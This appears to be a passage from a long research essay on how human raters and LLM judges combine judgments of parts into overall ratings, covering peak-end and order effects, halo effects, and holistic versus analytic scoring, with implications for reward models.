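If the same is true of text, layout will partly determine how additive a judgment is. Raters might treat tips more like separate items when they appear in a numbered list than in an essay. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

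### Rating each moment changes the overall rating

Asking people to judge the parts of an experience has much the same effect as dividing it. In Ariely's vise experiment, everyone went through the full set of patterns twice, once while continuously rating their pain and once without. Without continuous rating, overall ratings were 58.9 for rising pain and 48.3 for falling pain, a gap of 10.6 points on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation. With continuous rating, they were 55.2 and 51.4, a gap of 3.8 points.

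Ariely and Zauberman found the same thing with the annoying sounds, where continuous rating reduced the gap from about 28 points to 18. They suggest that people who report their feelings as they go divide the experience into parts for themselves. Ariely's simpler explanation is that people remember the numbers they have just given and use them. It is unclear whether the task changes how people remember the pain or only how they report it.

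*How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*, however, cites Fredrickson and Kahneman's work as showing that moment-by-moment ratings don't distort overall ones. In their second experiment, 96 students ranked the films without rating them continuously, and the rankings of those who knew about the task in advance correlated above 0.8 with the earlier ratings. Kahneman and colleagues also repeated the cold-water experiment without continuous ratings, and 24 of 37 people still chose the longer trial. But the films produced fairly steady feelings, so there was little trend for continuous rating to suppress. The cold-water result shows that people can prefer a better ending without rating continuously, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the rating.

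This complicates testing whether judgments of AI responses are decomposable. If the same raters score every sentence and then the whole answer, the sentence scores may well predict the overall score partly because the raters had to produce them. Using separate groups of raters for the parts and the whole would avoid this problem but add differences between people. The same concern applies to some of the evidence for the plain average. The colonoscopy patients had reported their pain every minute, which may be one reason the average predicted their memories so well.

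If additive judgments are easier to learn from, a developer could get them by asking people to judge each part of a response. But the overall judgments would be closer to an average of the parts than to a sum, because continuous rating also made Ariely's participants even less sensitive to length. A model trained on those judgments would learn what people approve of after scoring every part, which may differ from what they approve of when they only read the answer.

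### Where the rule is weaker

Most of the classic studies used experiences of one kind, such as steady pain. Li and Lapate had 60 students watch sequences of four to seven very short films, mixing pleasant and unpleasant ones. Peaks and endings had extra influence, and the ending mattered more in longer sequences, but the students didn't neglect duration, since films that took up more of a sequence counted for more. This is still different from a sum, because if every film became twice as long, each would take up the same share of the sequence and an average weighted by duration wouldn't change.

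*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) reviews two further limits. In one study, the influence of peaks and endings faded between three and seven weeks after the event, as people relied more on general knowledge of such events. In another, with samples from three countries, the duration-weighted average of people's feelings best predicted how they judged a whole day, and they largely ignored how the day had ended. That study used the Day Reconstruction Method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and rate each one. Ariely and Zauberman's results suggest that this procedure would itself push people towards an average.

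Good and bad experiences may also follow different rules, but the findings conflict. In Fredrickson and Kahneman's first experiment, adding the final feeling to the peak improved predictions for pleasant films but not for unpleasant ones. Li and Lapate found that negative ratings drove their peak-end effect. In *Are Student Teachers' Overall Expected Emotions Regarding Their Future Life*, which concerns expected feelings, overall pleasure leaned towards the best expected event, while overall discomfort stayed close to the average. I would not use different aggregation rules for good and bad sentences on this evidence.

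### An experience lived once and a text that can be reread

If peaks and endings dominate because people forget the rest, their influence should be smaller for text than for an experience like a colonoscopy, because a rater can reread the parts they have forgotten. Fredrickson and Kahneman's second experiment gives this some support. For unpleasant films, length correlated 0.24 with rankings by students who knew in advance that they would have to rank the films, and 0.12 with rankings by students who had to rely on memory. The difference was only marginally significant.

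Forgetting can't fully explain duration neglect. Most of the students in the cold-water experiment knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little to do with which one they chose. Kahneman and colleagues attribute the neglect to attention. A rater with the whole answer on the screen might likewise notice one striking error and the closing sentence, and give little thought to the rest.

Extra length also means something different in a text. Another minute of pain is bad in itself, so it's strange to prefer the longer trial, but another accurate sentence may help the reader or waste their time. A rater who marks an answer down for including it isn't necessarily making a mistake. The films had no plot so that their later moments wouldn't change the meaning of the earlier ones. In an answer, the last sentence can correct or contradict the first, and a rater who then rereads the first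 will judge it differently.

The comparison with lived experience is probably closest for long tasks. Few raters will reread the whole record of an agent's work on a software problem, and someone who talks to a voice assistant has no text to reread. Both judge largely from memory, so a bad moment or a poor ending could affect their ratings more than it would affect the rating of a short written answer.

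## Order effects in reading and conversation

When judging an answer as a whole, a rater who reads it from top to bottom may give more weight to the opening, which psychologists call a primacy effect, or to the ending, which they call a recency effect. Psychologists have found both, and small changes in procedure can change which one occurs.

### The same traits in reverse

In *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), Solomon Asch read six traits to 34 people: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. Another 24 people heard the same traits in reverse order. Most of the first group described an able person with some faults. Most of the second group described a "problem" person whose difficulties got in the way of their abilities. Asch argued that if an impression were the sum of each trait's separate effect, the same traits would always produce the same impression.

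This argument rules out only sums that ignore order, since a sum that gave early traits more weight would also favour the first description. But Asch also made the stronger claim that people interpret later traits to fit the first ones. "Impulsive" and "critical" tended to sound like virtues after "intelligent" and like faults after "envious". If he was right, order changes the traits' values as well as their weights, and no fixed set of weights can describe the judgment.

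Primacy can also occur when the items barely change in meaning. Hendrick and Costantini (1970), in *Number averaging behavior*, had 17 students listen to six numbers and guess their average. Three of the numbers were between 100 and 200, three were between 5 and 50, and the true average was always 95.8. The mean guess was 101.7 when the high numbers came first and 85.1 when the low ones did. The number 146 means the same wherever it appears in a list, so the students probably gave more weight to the early numbers. Primacy alone is therefore weak evidence for a change of meaning, though Asch could still be right about traits.

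Hendrick and Costantini also reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that primacy generally appears only when people give a single evaluation at the end. When people rated the person after every trait, or just said each trait aloud, the effect disappeared or became a recency effect. An annotator who scores every sentence of an answer may therefore weight the sentences differently from one who gives the whole answer a single score.

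Judging the parts first may also make the whole harder to judge. In another of Asch's experiments, people formed an impression of one person from the first three of six traits and of a second person from the last three, then learned that all six described the same person. Of these 52 people, 32 had difficulty forming a single impression, compared with 9 of 24 who had heard all six traits together.

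Order seems to have a real but modest effect on impressions. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, a record of attempts to replicate Asch's paper, lists a 2018 study by Sullivan that found a small primacy effect. The record also lists a failed replication, but it tested Asch's separate claim that warmth is especially important.

### A running belief

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, which they published in its best-known form in 1992, tries to explain when each effect occurs. It assumes that people start with some belief and adjust it as they encounter each new item:

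$$S_k=S_{k-1}+w_k\,[\,s(x_k)-R\,]$$

Here S_k is the strength of the belief after k items, from 0 to 1, and s(x_k) is the person's evaluation of item k. R is the reference point for that evaluation. When people treat each item as evidence for or against a claim, R is zero, s runs from −1 to 1, and the weight depends on the current belief:

$$w_k=\begin{cases}\alpha\,S_{k-1} & \text{if the item counts against the claim}\\ \beta\,(1-S_{k-1}) & \text{if it counts in favour}\end{cases}$$

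The constants α and β measure how sensitive the person is to negative and positive evidence. The weight of negative evidence grows with S, so the same negative evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. In *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues set out to test this prediction on experts.

Suppose a reader deciding whether to trust an answer starts at 0.5, with α and β both equal to 1. A good passage has a value of +0.5 and a bad one −0.8.

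| Opening | Closing | Trust after the opening | Trust after the closing |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Good | Good | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Bad | Good | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Good | Bad | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Bad | Bad | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The reader's trust ends at 0.15 if the bad passage comes last and at 0.55 if it comes first, which is a recency effect. The bad closing lowers trust by 0.60 after a good opening but by only 0.08 after a bad one, because there is little trust left to lose. Two good passages of different strengths, such as 0.5 and 0.2, bring trust to 0.8 in either order.

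Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, also summarize the model as predicting strong recency for mixed evidence and no order effect for consistent evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when the evidence was mixed. The effect was larger when the items were further apart in value, and people showed some recency even after training in the task.

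These predictions apply when people update after every item. If they give only one judgment at the end of a short, simple series, the model predicts primacy, because the first item sets the starting point and people make a single adjustment, usually too small, for everything else. If the items are complex, people tend to update one step at a time even when they give only one judgment, so the model predicts recency again. In a long series, people tire and pay less attention to new items, which shifts the judgment towards primacy. A chatbot's answer can be both complex and long, in which case the model doesn't give a clear prediction.

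### Weights that depend on position, and weights that don't only

Some versions of this process are additive. If R is the current belief and the weight is always one half, each new item moves the judgment halfway towards its own value. After three items, the result is

$$S_3=\tfrac18S_0+\tfrac18x_1+\tfrac14x_2+\tfrac12x_3$$

where the x's are the values of the items. The last item counts four times as much as the first, but no weight depends on the other items, so the judgment passes the swap test, like the earlier rating that added the trend of an experience to its average. A reward model that reads from left to right would have difficulty reproducing it, because the eventual weight of a sentence depends on how many sentences follow it. It could instead reward each change in the running judgment, which would make the value of a sentence depend on what came before.

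The reader in the table fails the swap test. Replacing the bad opening with the good one raises final trust by 0.325 when the closing is good, but by only 0.13 when the closing is bad. Because the weight of the opening depends on the quality of the closing, no set of position weights fits these four judgments on this scale. A change of scale could remove the interaction. If the good and bad passages had values of +0.5 and −0.5, the same formula would pass the test and still produce recency, with final trust of 0.375 in one order and 0.625 in the other. To detect the interaction, a researcher therefore has to vary the quality of the parts as well as their order.

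### Rating each turn or the whole conversation

Researchers who evaluate chatbots have for years collected ratings of both individual turns and complete conversations. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of doing this, using early versions of BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot. In one method, crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply at every turn. In another, people read two complete conversations and chose the better speaker.

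Judging turn by turn and judging whole conversations could give very different results. When BlenderBot competed against a model not trained on dialogue, people chose BlenderBot's reply as more human-sounding 84% of the time, excluding the first turn. When they judged whole conversations, they chose BlenderBot only 54% of the time. The turn-level figure also depends on how turns are combined, and rises to 93% if each conversation counts as a win for the model that won more of its turns.

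The gap between judgments of single replies and judgments of whole conversations may come from who was judging. The people who chose between replies were taking part in the conversation, while those who compared whole conversations were reading other people's. Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply may be more obvious to the person who receives it, which would explain the gap even if people judge a conversation by adding up its turns.

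Smith and colleagues' evidence on order comes from a third method, in which each worker rated every reply from one chatbot and then rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. In a regression, ratings of later replies generally predicted the final rating more strongly, which they call a possible recency bias. But the early replies were often greetings, and a rater can learn little about a chatbot from a good "Hi, how are you?" Scoring every reply may also have encouraged recency, as it did in the experiments with traits. But Ariely found that continuous rating made the ending of a painful experience matter less, so it is hard to know which way the procedure biased these results.

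*User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021) introduced ConTurE, a set of 119 written conversations with a rating for every turn. It also compared turn and conversation ratings in a separate set of 687 spoken conversations between real users and an Amazon chatbot. Users rated their own conversations, and an annotator later marked each reply as acceptable or not and rated the conversation as a whole. The average of the turn marks tracked the annotators' overall ratings reasonably well but didn't track the users' ratings. Later turns also had more effect on the overall ratings, although the paper doesn't say how much more.

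Ghazarian and colleagues attribute the difference to memory, since annotators could reread the conversation while users had only heard it. Memory may be part of the explanation, but the same annotators also judged both the individual turns and the whole conversation, while the users never rated the turns. A user and an annotator could disagree about a conversation even if both remembered it perfectly.

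A study of written conversations suggests that this disagreement matters a great deal. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) collected 1,131 conversations in which a person played the part of a search assistant. Earlier messages stayed on the screen, so forgetting should have mattered less. Chu and colleagues tried to predict which of two conversations the same user had found more satisfying. A plain average of the user's own turn ratings was right 87% of the time, compared with 67% for a plain average of outsiders' turn ratings and 50% for guessing. The 87% probably overstates how well averaging works, because users rated all the turns immediately before they rated the conversation.

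The order effect in this study went the other way. Predictions improved when early turns counted more, though only by about one percentage point with users' own turn ratings and one and a half with outsiders'. Perhaps people asked their main question first and cared less about the follow-ups. By contrast, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, found that a successful suggestion in the last turn mattered more than earlier turns, which makes sense if the user came for a suggestion. Across these studies, the turns that mattered most may have been those with the useful content, but none of the three regressions or correlations can separate a turn's position from its content.

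There are still practical reasons to rate turns. In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019), annotators of conversations with Alexa agreed closely when they rated single replies (a correlation of 0.94) but poorly when they rated the conversation so far (0.20). Adding predicted turn ratings to a model that classified whole conversations as satisfactory or not raised its accuracy from 68% to 79%. But the annotators knew the whole conversation and took the user's next reaction into account, so they were not rating each reply in isolation.

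All of these results are now mainly of historical interest because the chatbots were much weaker than current assistants, and people may weigh the parts of a conversation differently when it contains no obvious nonsense. Newer work hasn't resolved the question. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, mention that a few key turns may dominate a user's experience, but they present this as a reason to study individual turns, not as a finding. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites evidence that people give the most recent outcome disproportionate weight, but that evidence concerns a series of outcomes, not the parts of a text.

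In a master's thesis, *Modelling retrospective evaluation of situational interdependence in conversations*, Uno (2024) looked for the peak-end rule in recorded conversations between two people and didn't find it either. A language model had estimated how the speakers saw the situation at each moment, and Uno thinks inaccurate estimates may largely explain the null result. A plain average of the same estimates predicted the speakers' later judgments even less well than the rule did. This is weak evidence against the rule, and almost no evidence about how people remember talking to a machine.

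### What annotators read before they choose

A sentence can affect a judgment only if the rater reads it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 people read pairs of chatbot answers before choosing the more helpful one. The text stayed blurred until the reader moved the mouse over it, which made mouse position an inexpensive substitute for eye tracking. Three annotators judged each of the 1,000 pairs, and the answers averaged about 135 words.

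Annotators seldom skipped words at the start of an answer and skipped more and more towards the end. They also skipped more words in the answer they rejected than in the one they chose (21.7 against 15.6 on average). De Langis and colleagues suggest that people often recognize the worse answer early and stop reading it. This fits the prefix bias that Lambert describes in preference data and makes a strong recency effect less likely for written answers, at least when raters hurry.

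Early stopping would also make judgments configural. If a poor opening makes half the raters stop before the closing sentence, that sentence is worth half as much on average, just as the vague opening halved the value of the closing. A reward for each sentence would have to account for the chance that a rater reached it.

The study doesn't establish that this happens, because it didn't vary the openings. People may also skip more when they have to uncover the text with a mouse, which several participants in a pilot complained slowed them down. Skipping doesn't seem to have made the choices less consistent. Pairs of annotators who agreed had uncovered 58% of the words, compared with 57% for pairs who disagreed.

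Annotators returned to the prompt or to an answer after leaving it in 54% of trials. They reread the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials and the one they rejected in 25%. Among those who reread anything, 74% looked at their chosen answer last, perhaps to confirm a decision they had already made. If so, a rater who can reread the text won't necessarily correct a first impression. Annotators showed no bias towards whichever answer appeared first, but this finding doesn't cover the order of sentences within an answer.

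### Moving the parts of one answer

The evidence on single written answers is thin. The reading study shows where people look, but not how much each sentence affects their choice, and a list of six adjectives is a poor model of a paragraph. A more direct experiment would reorder an answer without changing its content.

Travel tips would suit an experiment on order effects because each tip makes sense by itself. A researcher could write a good and a bad version of each of four tips, combine them into answers, and present every combination in several orders. One group of raters would see a single version of each answer and give only an overall rating. A separate group would rate the tips one at a time, so that scoring the parts couldn't influence the overall ratings. Recording how far people read would help show whether a tip had little weight because raters discounted it or because they never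 reached it.

If moving a bad tip from the end to the beginning changes the overall rating, rewards that score each part without regard to its position are wrong. The researcher would then apply the swap test to the first and last tips to find out whether a sum that weights each part by its position is good enough.

Such an experiment would need about 400 independent ratings of each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two orders. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take about 800 ratings of each of the four versions. The results would apply mainly to answers that resemble lists, because most explanations and arguments stop making sense when their sentences are reordered. Those are also the answers whose parts seem most likely to depend on one another.

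## Halo effects, when the whole shapes the judgment of its parts

Using separate raters for the tips and the complete answers has another advantage, because a rater's opinion of the whole answer can also affect how they judge its parts. A rater who already likes an answer may find its explanations clearer and its facts more believable than a rater with no opinion of it would. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which an overall impression, or one salient aspect, changes how people rate other aspects. Most of the research is about aspects rather than segments, so it applies most directly to rubrics.

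### True and illusory halo

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an old textbook, gives Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated 0.64 with ratings of character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique.

Intelligence and physique are unlikely to be that closely related, though even a perfectly fair judge might have produced some correlation, since cadets who are good at one thing may well be good at another. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, call real overlap between the qualities "true halo" and overlap caused by the rater's biases "illusory halo". A correlation between two sets of ratings can contain both.

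Differences in taste can also produce a correlation. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, imagine a football player who likes hearty men and admires muscular ones, and a drama student who likes witty men and admires lean ones. If hearty men tend to be muscular and witty men tend to be lean, both students will rate the men they like as better looking, even though neither rating influenced the other.

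### A warm teacher and a cold one

Nisbett and Wilson therefore ran an experiment in which 118 students watched a seven-minute interview with a psychology instructor, a Belgian with a noticeable French accent. In one version the instructor was enthusiastic and respectful of students. In the other he was cold, and explained that he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. The students rated how much they would like him as a teacher, and then how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

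Students who saw the warm version rated their liking for him at an average of 5.48 on an eight-point scale, compared with 3.18 for those who saw the cold one. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. His accent irritated about half of the students who saw the warm version and the great majority of those who saw the cold one.

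To check whether the teacher had simply smiled more in the warm version, Nisbett and Wilson showed the videos without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. His accent may still have been harsher in the cold version, which a silent video can't test, so the result for accent is less secure than those for appearance and mannerisms.

Most of the students who were asked whether their liking had affected their other ratings said it hadn't. Students who saw the cold version tended to get the influence backwards, saying that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. An annotator who explains a preference by listing an answer's faults may be making the same mistake.

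The students' ratings may not have been wrong, though. The questionnaire asked how they would feel about each characteristic if they took his course, and the same habit may be more irritating in an unpleasant person. The ratings would then be configural, much like judgments of Asch's traits, whose meaning seemed to depend on the traits around them. Halo is more clearly an error when the judgment concerns something the rest of the response can't change, such as whether a date is correct.

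### The same essays with different raters

Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, tried to separate true from illusory halo in essay marking. They had 2,000 essays by seventh-grade students scored on four qualities: development of ideas, organization, voice, and conventions such as spelling and grammar. Four groups of 40 raters each scored a single quality, and a fifth group of 40 scored all four. Two raters from each group read every essay, and the researchers added each pair's scores together.

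| Qualities | Correlation with different raters | Correlation with the same raters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Development and organization | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Development and voice | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Organization and voice | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Development and conventions | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Organization and conventions | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Voice and conventions | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The correlations averaged 0.54 when different people scored the two qualities and 0.67 when the same people scored both. Halo therefore seems to have raised the correlations noticeably, but most of the correlation remained without it. Lai and colleagues didn't assign raters to groups at random, and the groups differed in age, although their ratings were about equally consistent.

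Some of the correlations in the last column are too high for true halo to explain. When two raters scored all four qualities, their scores correlated only 0.43 on development and 0.48 on organization. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the sum of two raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.60 for development and 0.65 for organization. If a rater's errors on the two qualities were unrelated, these sums could correlate at most √(0.60 × 0.65), or about 0.62, even if the best-developed essays were always the best organized. They correlated 0.73. Raters who were too generous about an essay's development must therefore have tended to be too generous about its organization.

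Some of the correlation that remains when different raters score different qualities may not be true halo. Someone who scores only organization still reads the whole essay, including the spelling mistakes. If bad spelling makes everyone think less of an essay's organization, using separate raters won't remove the effect. Lai and colleagues found, to their surprise, that scores from the single-quality raters also shared a component that the four qualities didn't account for.

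More recent work suggests that spelling influences judgments of grammar. In *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues (2026) had 200 trainee teachers each rate four short stories by sixth-graders who were learning English. The trainees rated each story on nine criteria, and the researchers used two trained experts' ratings as the measure of true quality. The trainees' ratings of grammatical correctness correlated 0.50 with the experts'. But when the researchers predicted the trainees' grammar ratings from the experts' ratings of all nine criteria at once, the experts' grammar ratings had no significant effect. Their spelling ratings had the largest effect (a standardized weight of 0.27), followed by their vocabulary ratings (0.24).

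The criteria overlap, so a regression may divide the credit between them somewhat arbitrarily. Most of the trainees had never marked an English text, and they gave every story an overall rating before they scored the criteria, which may have encouraged halo. Still, Trüb and colleagues describe several experiments that changed one feature of a text and support the same conclusion. In one, by Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), raters, even when they used a rubric, gave high marks for content to a well-spelled text that didn't address the required content, and low marks to a badly spelled text that did.

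### Why part ratings can predict a judgment they didn't produce

One way to test whether overall judgments are sums of part judgments is to ask people for both and see how well the part judgments predict the overall one. Because of the halo effect, they can predict it well even when people didn't base their overall judgment on the parts.

Suppose a rater forms an overall impression G entirely from an answer's tone. The answer has four aspects whose true qualities, q₁ to q₄, are unrelated to the tone and to one another, and all five quantities vary equally. When the rater scores the aspects, half of each score comes from its true quality and half from the overall impression:

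$$P_i=\tfrac12\,q_i+\tfrac12\,G$$

The average of the four part ratings then correlates 0.89 with the overall rating and accounts for 80% of its variation. With ten aspects, the correlation rises to 0.95, because averaging tends to cancel out the true qualities but not the overall impression. A developer who improved all four aspects but left the tone alone wouldn't raise the overall rating at all, even though anyone looking at these correlations would probably conclude that the rater had added up the aspects.

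Having one group rate the whole and another rate the parts removes the effect of any one rater's personal impression. In the example, if the second group ignored the tone, the correlation would fall to zero. This may partly explain why, in Chu and colleagues' study of search conversations, users' own turn ratings predicted their overall satisfaction much better than outsiders' turn ratings did. But if the tone affects everyone in the same way, the correlation stays at 0.89 even with separate raters.

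A stronger design, as in the swap test, changes one part of the response and keeps the rest the same. If the ratings of the unchanged parts change, raters aren't judging the parts independently. The main drawback is that researchers have to write matched versions of each text, so they usually test only a few, and the results may not hold for others.

### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), an early study of language models, used both of these precautions. It collected 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by models that are now very outdated. One group of crowdworkers rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error.

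Hosking and colleagues then fitted a weighted sum of the errors to the overall scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no weight, but they were so rare that this is only weak evidence that people don't care about them.

Factual errors may have received a low weight because raters didn't notice them, since checking facts takes much more work than spotting a refusal. The crowdworkers who marked the errors also agreed with one another least about factual ones, and a regression tends to give noisy measurements less weight. The low weight therefore doesn't show that people care little about accuracy. Whatever the reason for it, a reward model trained on the overall scores gets little information from them about whether an answer is true.

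As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues had annotators look for errors in some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. The instructions told annotators to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, so these answers should have seemed just as accurate as the others. Annotators still marked more factual errors and more self-contradictions in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators decided these answers were bad and then assumed they contained mistakes.

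In a second experiment, they used hidden instructions to make models write in a more assertive or more cautious tone, or in more complex or simpler language. Separate groups again rated the overall quality of 1,500 texts and marked their errors. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves, which provides a useful but not fully impartial standard. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and more when the answer sounded assertive. In cautious answers, excluding refusals, crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in ordinary answers, while the researchers found fewer.

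This problem affects rubrics as well as overall ratings. If a developer trains a separate accuracy score on crowdworkers' labels, a confident tone can raise both that score and the overall one. Assertiveness correlated 0.68 with overall quality in this experiment, although better answers may also have deserved to sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers had similar quality ratings. RLHF may have rewarded the confident tone, but the comparison included only one such model, so it can't establish the cause.

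Current models probably make fewer obvious mistakes than these did. That could make the bias matter less, or it could make the bias worse, because the remaining errors would mainly be ones that raters can't catch without looking something up.

### Asking about the parts changes the overall rating

Asking people to rate the parts of an experience can also change how they rate the whole, which doesn't fit the usual picture of the halo effect. In ten preregistered experiments, consumer researchers found that people gave a disappointing experience a higher overall rating when they could also rate specific attributes. For example, people who imagined a restaurant with bad service rated it higher overall if they could also rate the food, service, ambiance and value. The extra questions made no difference to ratings of good experiences.

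Asking only about the bad attributes raised the overall rating, but asking only about the good ones did not, which is evidence against the explanation that the questions remind people of what went well. The researchers conclude that people don't like being negative twice, so once they have given the service a low score, they leave some of that criticism out of the overall rating. Writing a comment in a text box did not have the same effect. In the last experiment, the overall ratings were also less useful for prediction when people had rated the attributes.

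The effect may not carry over to chatbot ratings, because eight of the ten experiments used imaginary experiences and people may feel less need to be kind when rating a chatbot than when rating a waiter. If it does carry over, a developer who adds a rubric to a rating form will get milder overall ratings of flawed answers. A model trained on those ratings would be penalized less for serious flaws than one trained on ratings from a single-question form.

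### Halo in AI judges

AI raters can show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) asked GPT-4 to score summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, all in one output. Coherence means how well the sentences work together, and consistency means whether the summary agrees with the article's facts. A well-organized summary can get the facts wrong, yet GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

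The human figure may be somewhat low because the experts gave most summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and scores that vary so little tend to correlate weakly. Even so, a correlation of 0.979 means GPT-4's second score was almost completely predictable from its first, so a rubric that added the two would be close to counting one score twice.

Stureborg and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which an earlier number pulls later ones towards it. This is plausible because a language model's earlier scores are part of its input when it produces the next one. With the older GPT-3.5, they also varied where coherence came in the list of criteria. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.400 when it scored coherence first and 0.368 when it scored coherence last. This decline is fairly small, so anchoring may not be the whole explanation. GPT-4 might also have formed one general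 impression of each summary and used it for every criterion.

A common precaution is to ask an LLM judge about each criterion in a separate request. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, cite the halo effect as a reason for doing this. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 text-criterion pairs, scoring the criteria one at a time and then all together. They mainly wanted to know whether cheaper classifiers could replace these judges, and they reached the same conclusions with both methods.

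This is mildly reassuring about newer models, but it doesn't measure halo. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the judges' verdicts with human labels, which may contain halo too if the labelers scored several criteria together. Also, a judge that scores one criterion at a time still reads the entire response, as did the essay raters who scored only organization. A better test would be to insert a factual error into a well-written answer and see whether the judge's clarity score falls.

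## Whole ratings and part ratings of the same texts

Teachers can give an essay one overall mark (holistic rating), or they can mark its aspects separately and combine the marks (analytic rating). When the same texts are rated both ways, we can check how closely the combined marks match the overall marks. A close match is stronger evidence that overall judgments are decomposable if different people rated the parts and the whole, because a rater's overall impression of a text can influence how they rate its parts (the halo effect).

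Several recent studies collected ratings of both whole texts and their parts. Most aimed to make evaluation cheaper or more reliable, not to test whether the part ratings add up to the whole rating, so their results need some interpretation.

### Predicting the overall choice from a sum

The best evidence for decomposition comes from speech. In *SPEECHCRITIC*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked native Japanese speakers to listen to an English recording and two Japanese versions of it. Most of the Japanese versions came from speech synthesis systems. The listeners chose the better version overall, then chose the better one or declared a tie on each of five aspects: resemblance to the original speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation, and audio artifacts such as glitches. Three people judged most pairs.

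For each aspect, the researchers subtracted the votes for version B from the votes for version A and divided by the number of listeners. They then added the five results with equal weight. If two of three listeners prefer A's pronunciation and the third calls it a tie, pronunciation scores +0.67. If one listener prefers A's emotion and two prefer B's, emotion scores −0.33. If the other three aspects tie, the total is +0.33, which predicts that most listeners will choose A.

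This sum predicted the majority's overall choice in 93.0% of 302 pairs. A more flexible model, which could give each aspect its own weight and accounted for how often listeners declared a tie, did slightly worse, at 92.1%. When the researchers repeated the study with Spanish, where listeners agreed less with one another, the equal-weight sum was right for 82.6% of 293 pairs.

These impressive figures support additivity less than they seem to, because the flexible model was also a weighted sum, with no term for interactions between aspects. Its failure to do better suggests that the aspects matter about equally, or that 302 pairs are too few to estimate separate weights. It doesn't show whether the importance of one aspect depends on the others.

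Many pairs probably didn't require listeners to trade one aspect off against another, either. In a separate test set of similar pairs, the majority's verdict on an aspect was a tie 55% of the time, so the two versions typically differed on only about two of the five aspects. If one version has better timing and the other aspects tie, almost any sensible rule for combining them would favor that version. The paper doesn't report a separate result for the more informative pairs, in which each version wins on some aspects.

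A halo effect could also have raised the match, because the listeners chose an overall winner before they judged the aspects. The instructions did tell them to judge the aspects independently and explained that the overall winner might lose on some of them. Huo and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show that the sum caused the choice.

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) avoided this problem by having software and AI models score the parts. They gathered 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, and scored about 5,000 of these pairs on nine features: specificity, grammar, fluency, completeness, coherence, relevance, conciseness, use of examples and factuality. A weighted sum of the differences in these scores predicted the preferred answer 68% of the time on pairs that weren't used to set the weights. Three older AI models given both answers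 in full (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout) did so 68% or 69% of the time.

The weighted sum therefore did about as well as AI judges that could consider how the parts of an answer fit together. But both methods got almost a third of the choices wrong, and guessing would get half wrong. Some of those errors must be noise in the preferences. About 70% of the sampled pairs came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the "preferred" answer is the one that was posted later but scored higher. Some voters may have read only one of the two answers, so these scores are a poor substitute for one person's overall judgment.

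The weights are also hard to interpret as the values of the parts. Coherence had a weight of 0.59 and completeness 0.41, but relevance had a weight of −0.31. Taken literally, the negative weight means a more relevant answer is less likely to win if its other scores stay the same. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers score well on relevance but lose. The negative weight could also result from overlap between the features, because the same kind of AI evaluator scored relevance, coherence, fluency and completeness, and a regression can easily give one of several overlapping scores a negative weight. Either way, a developer who used these weights as a reward would penalize relevance.

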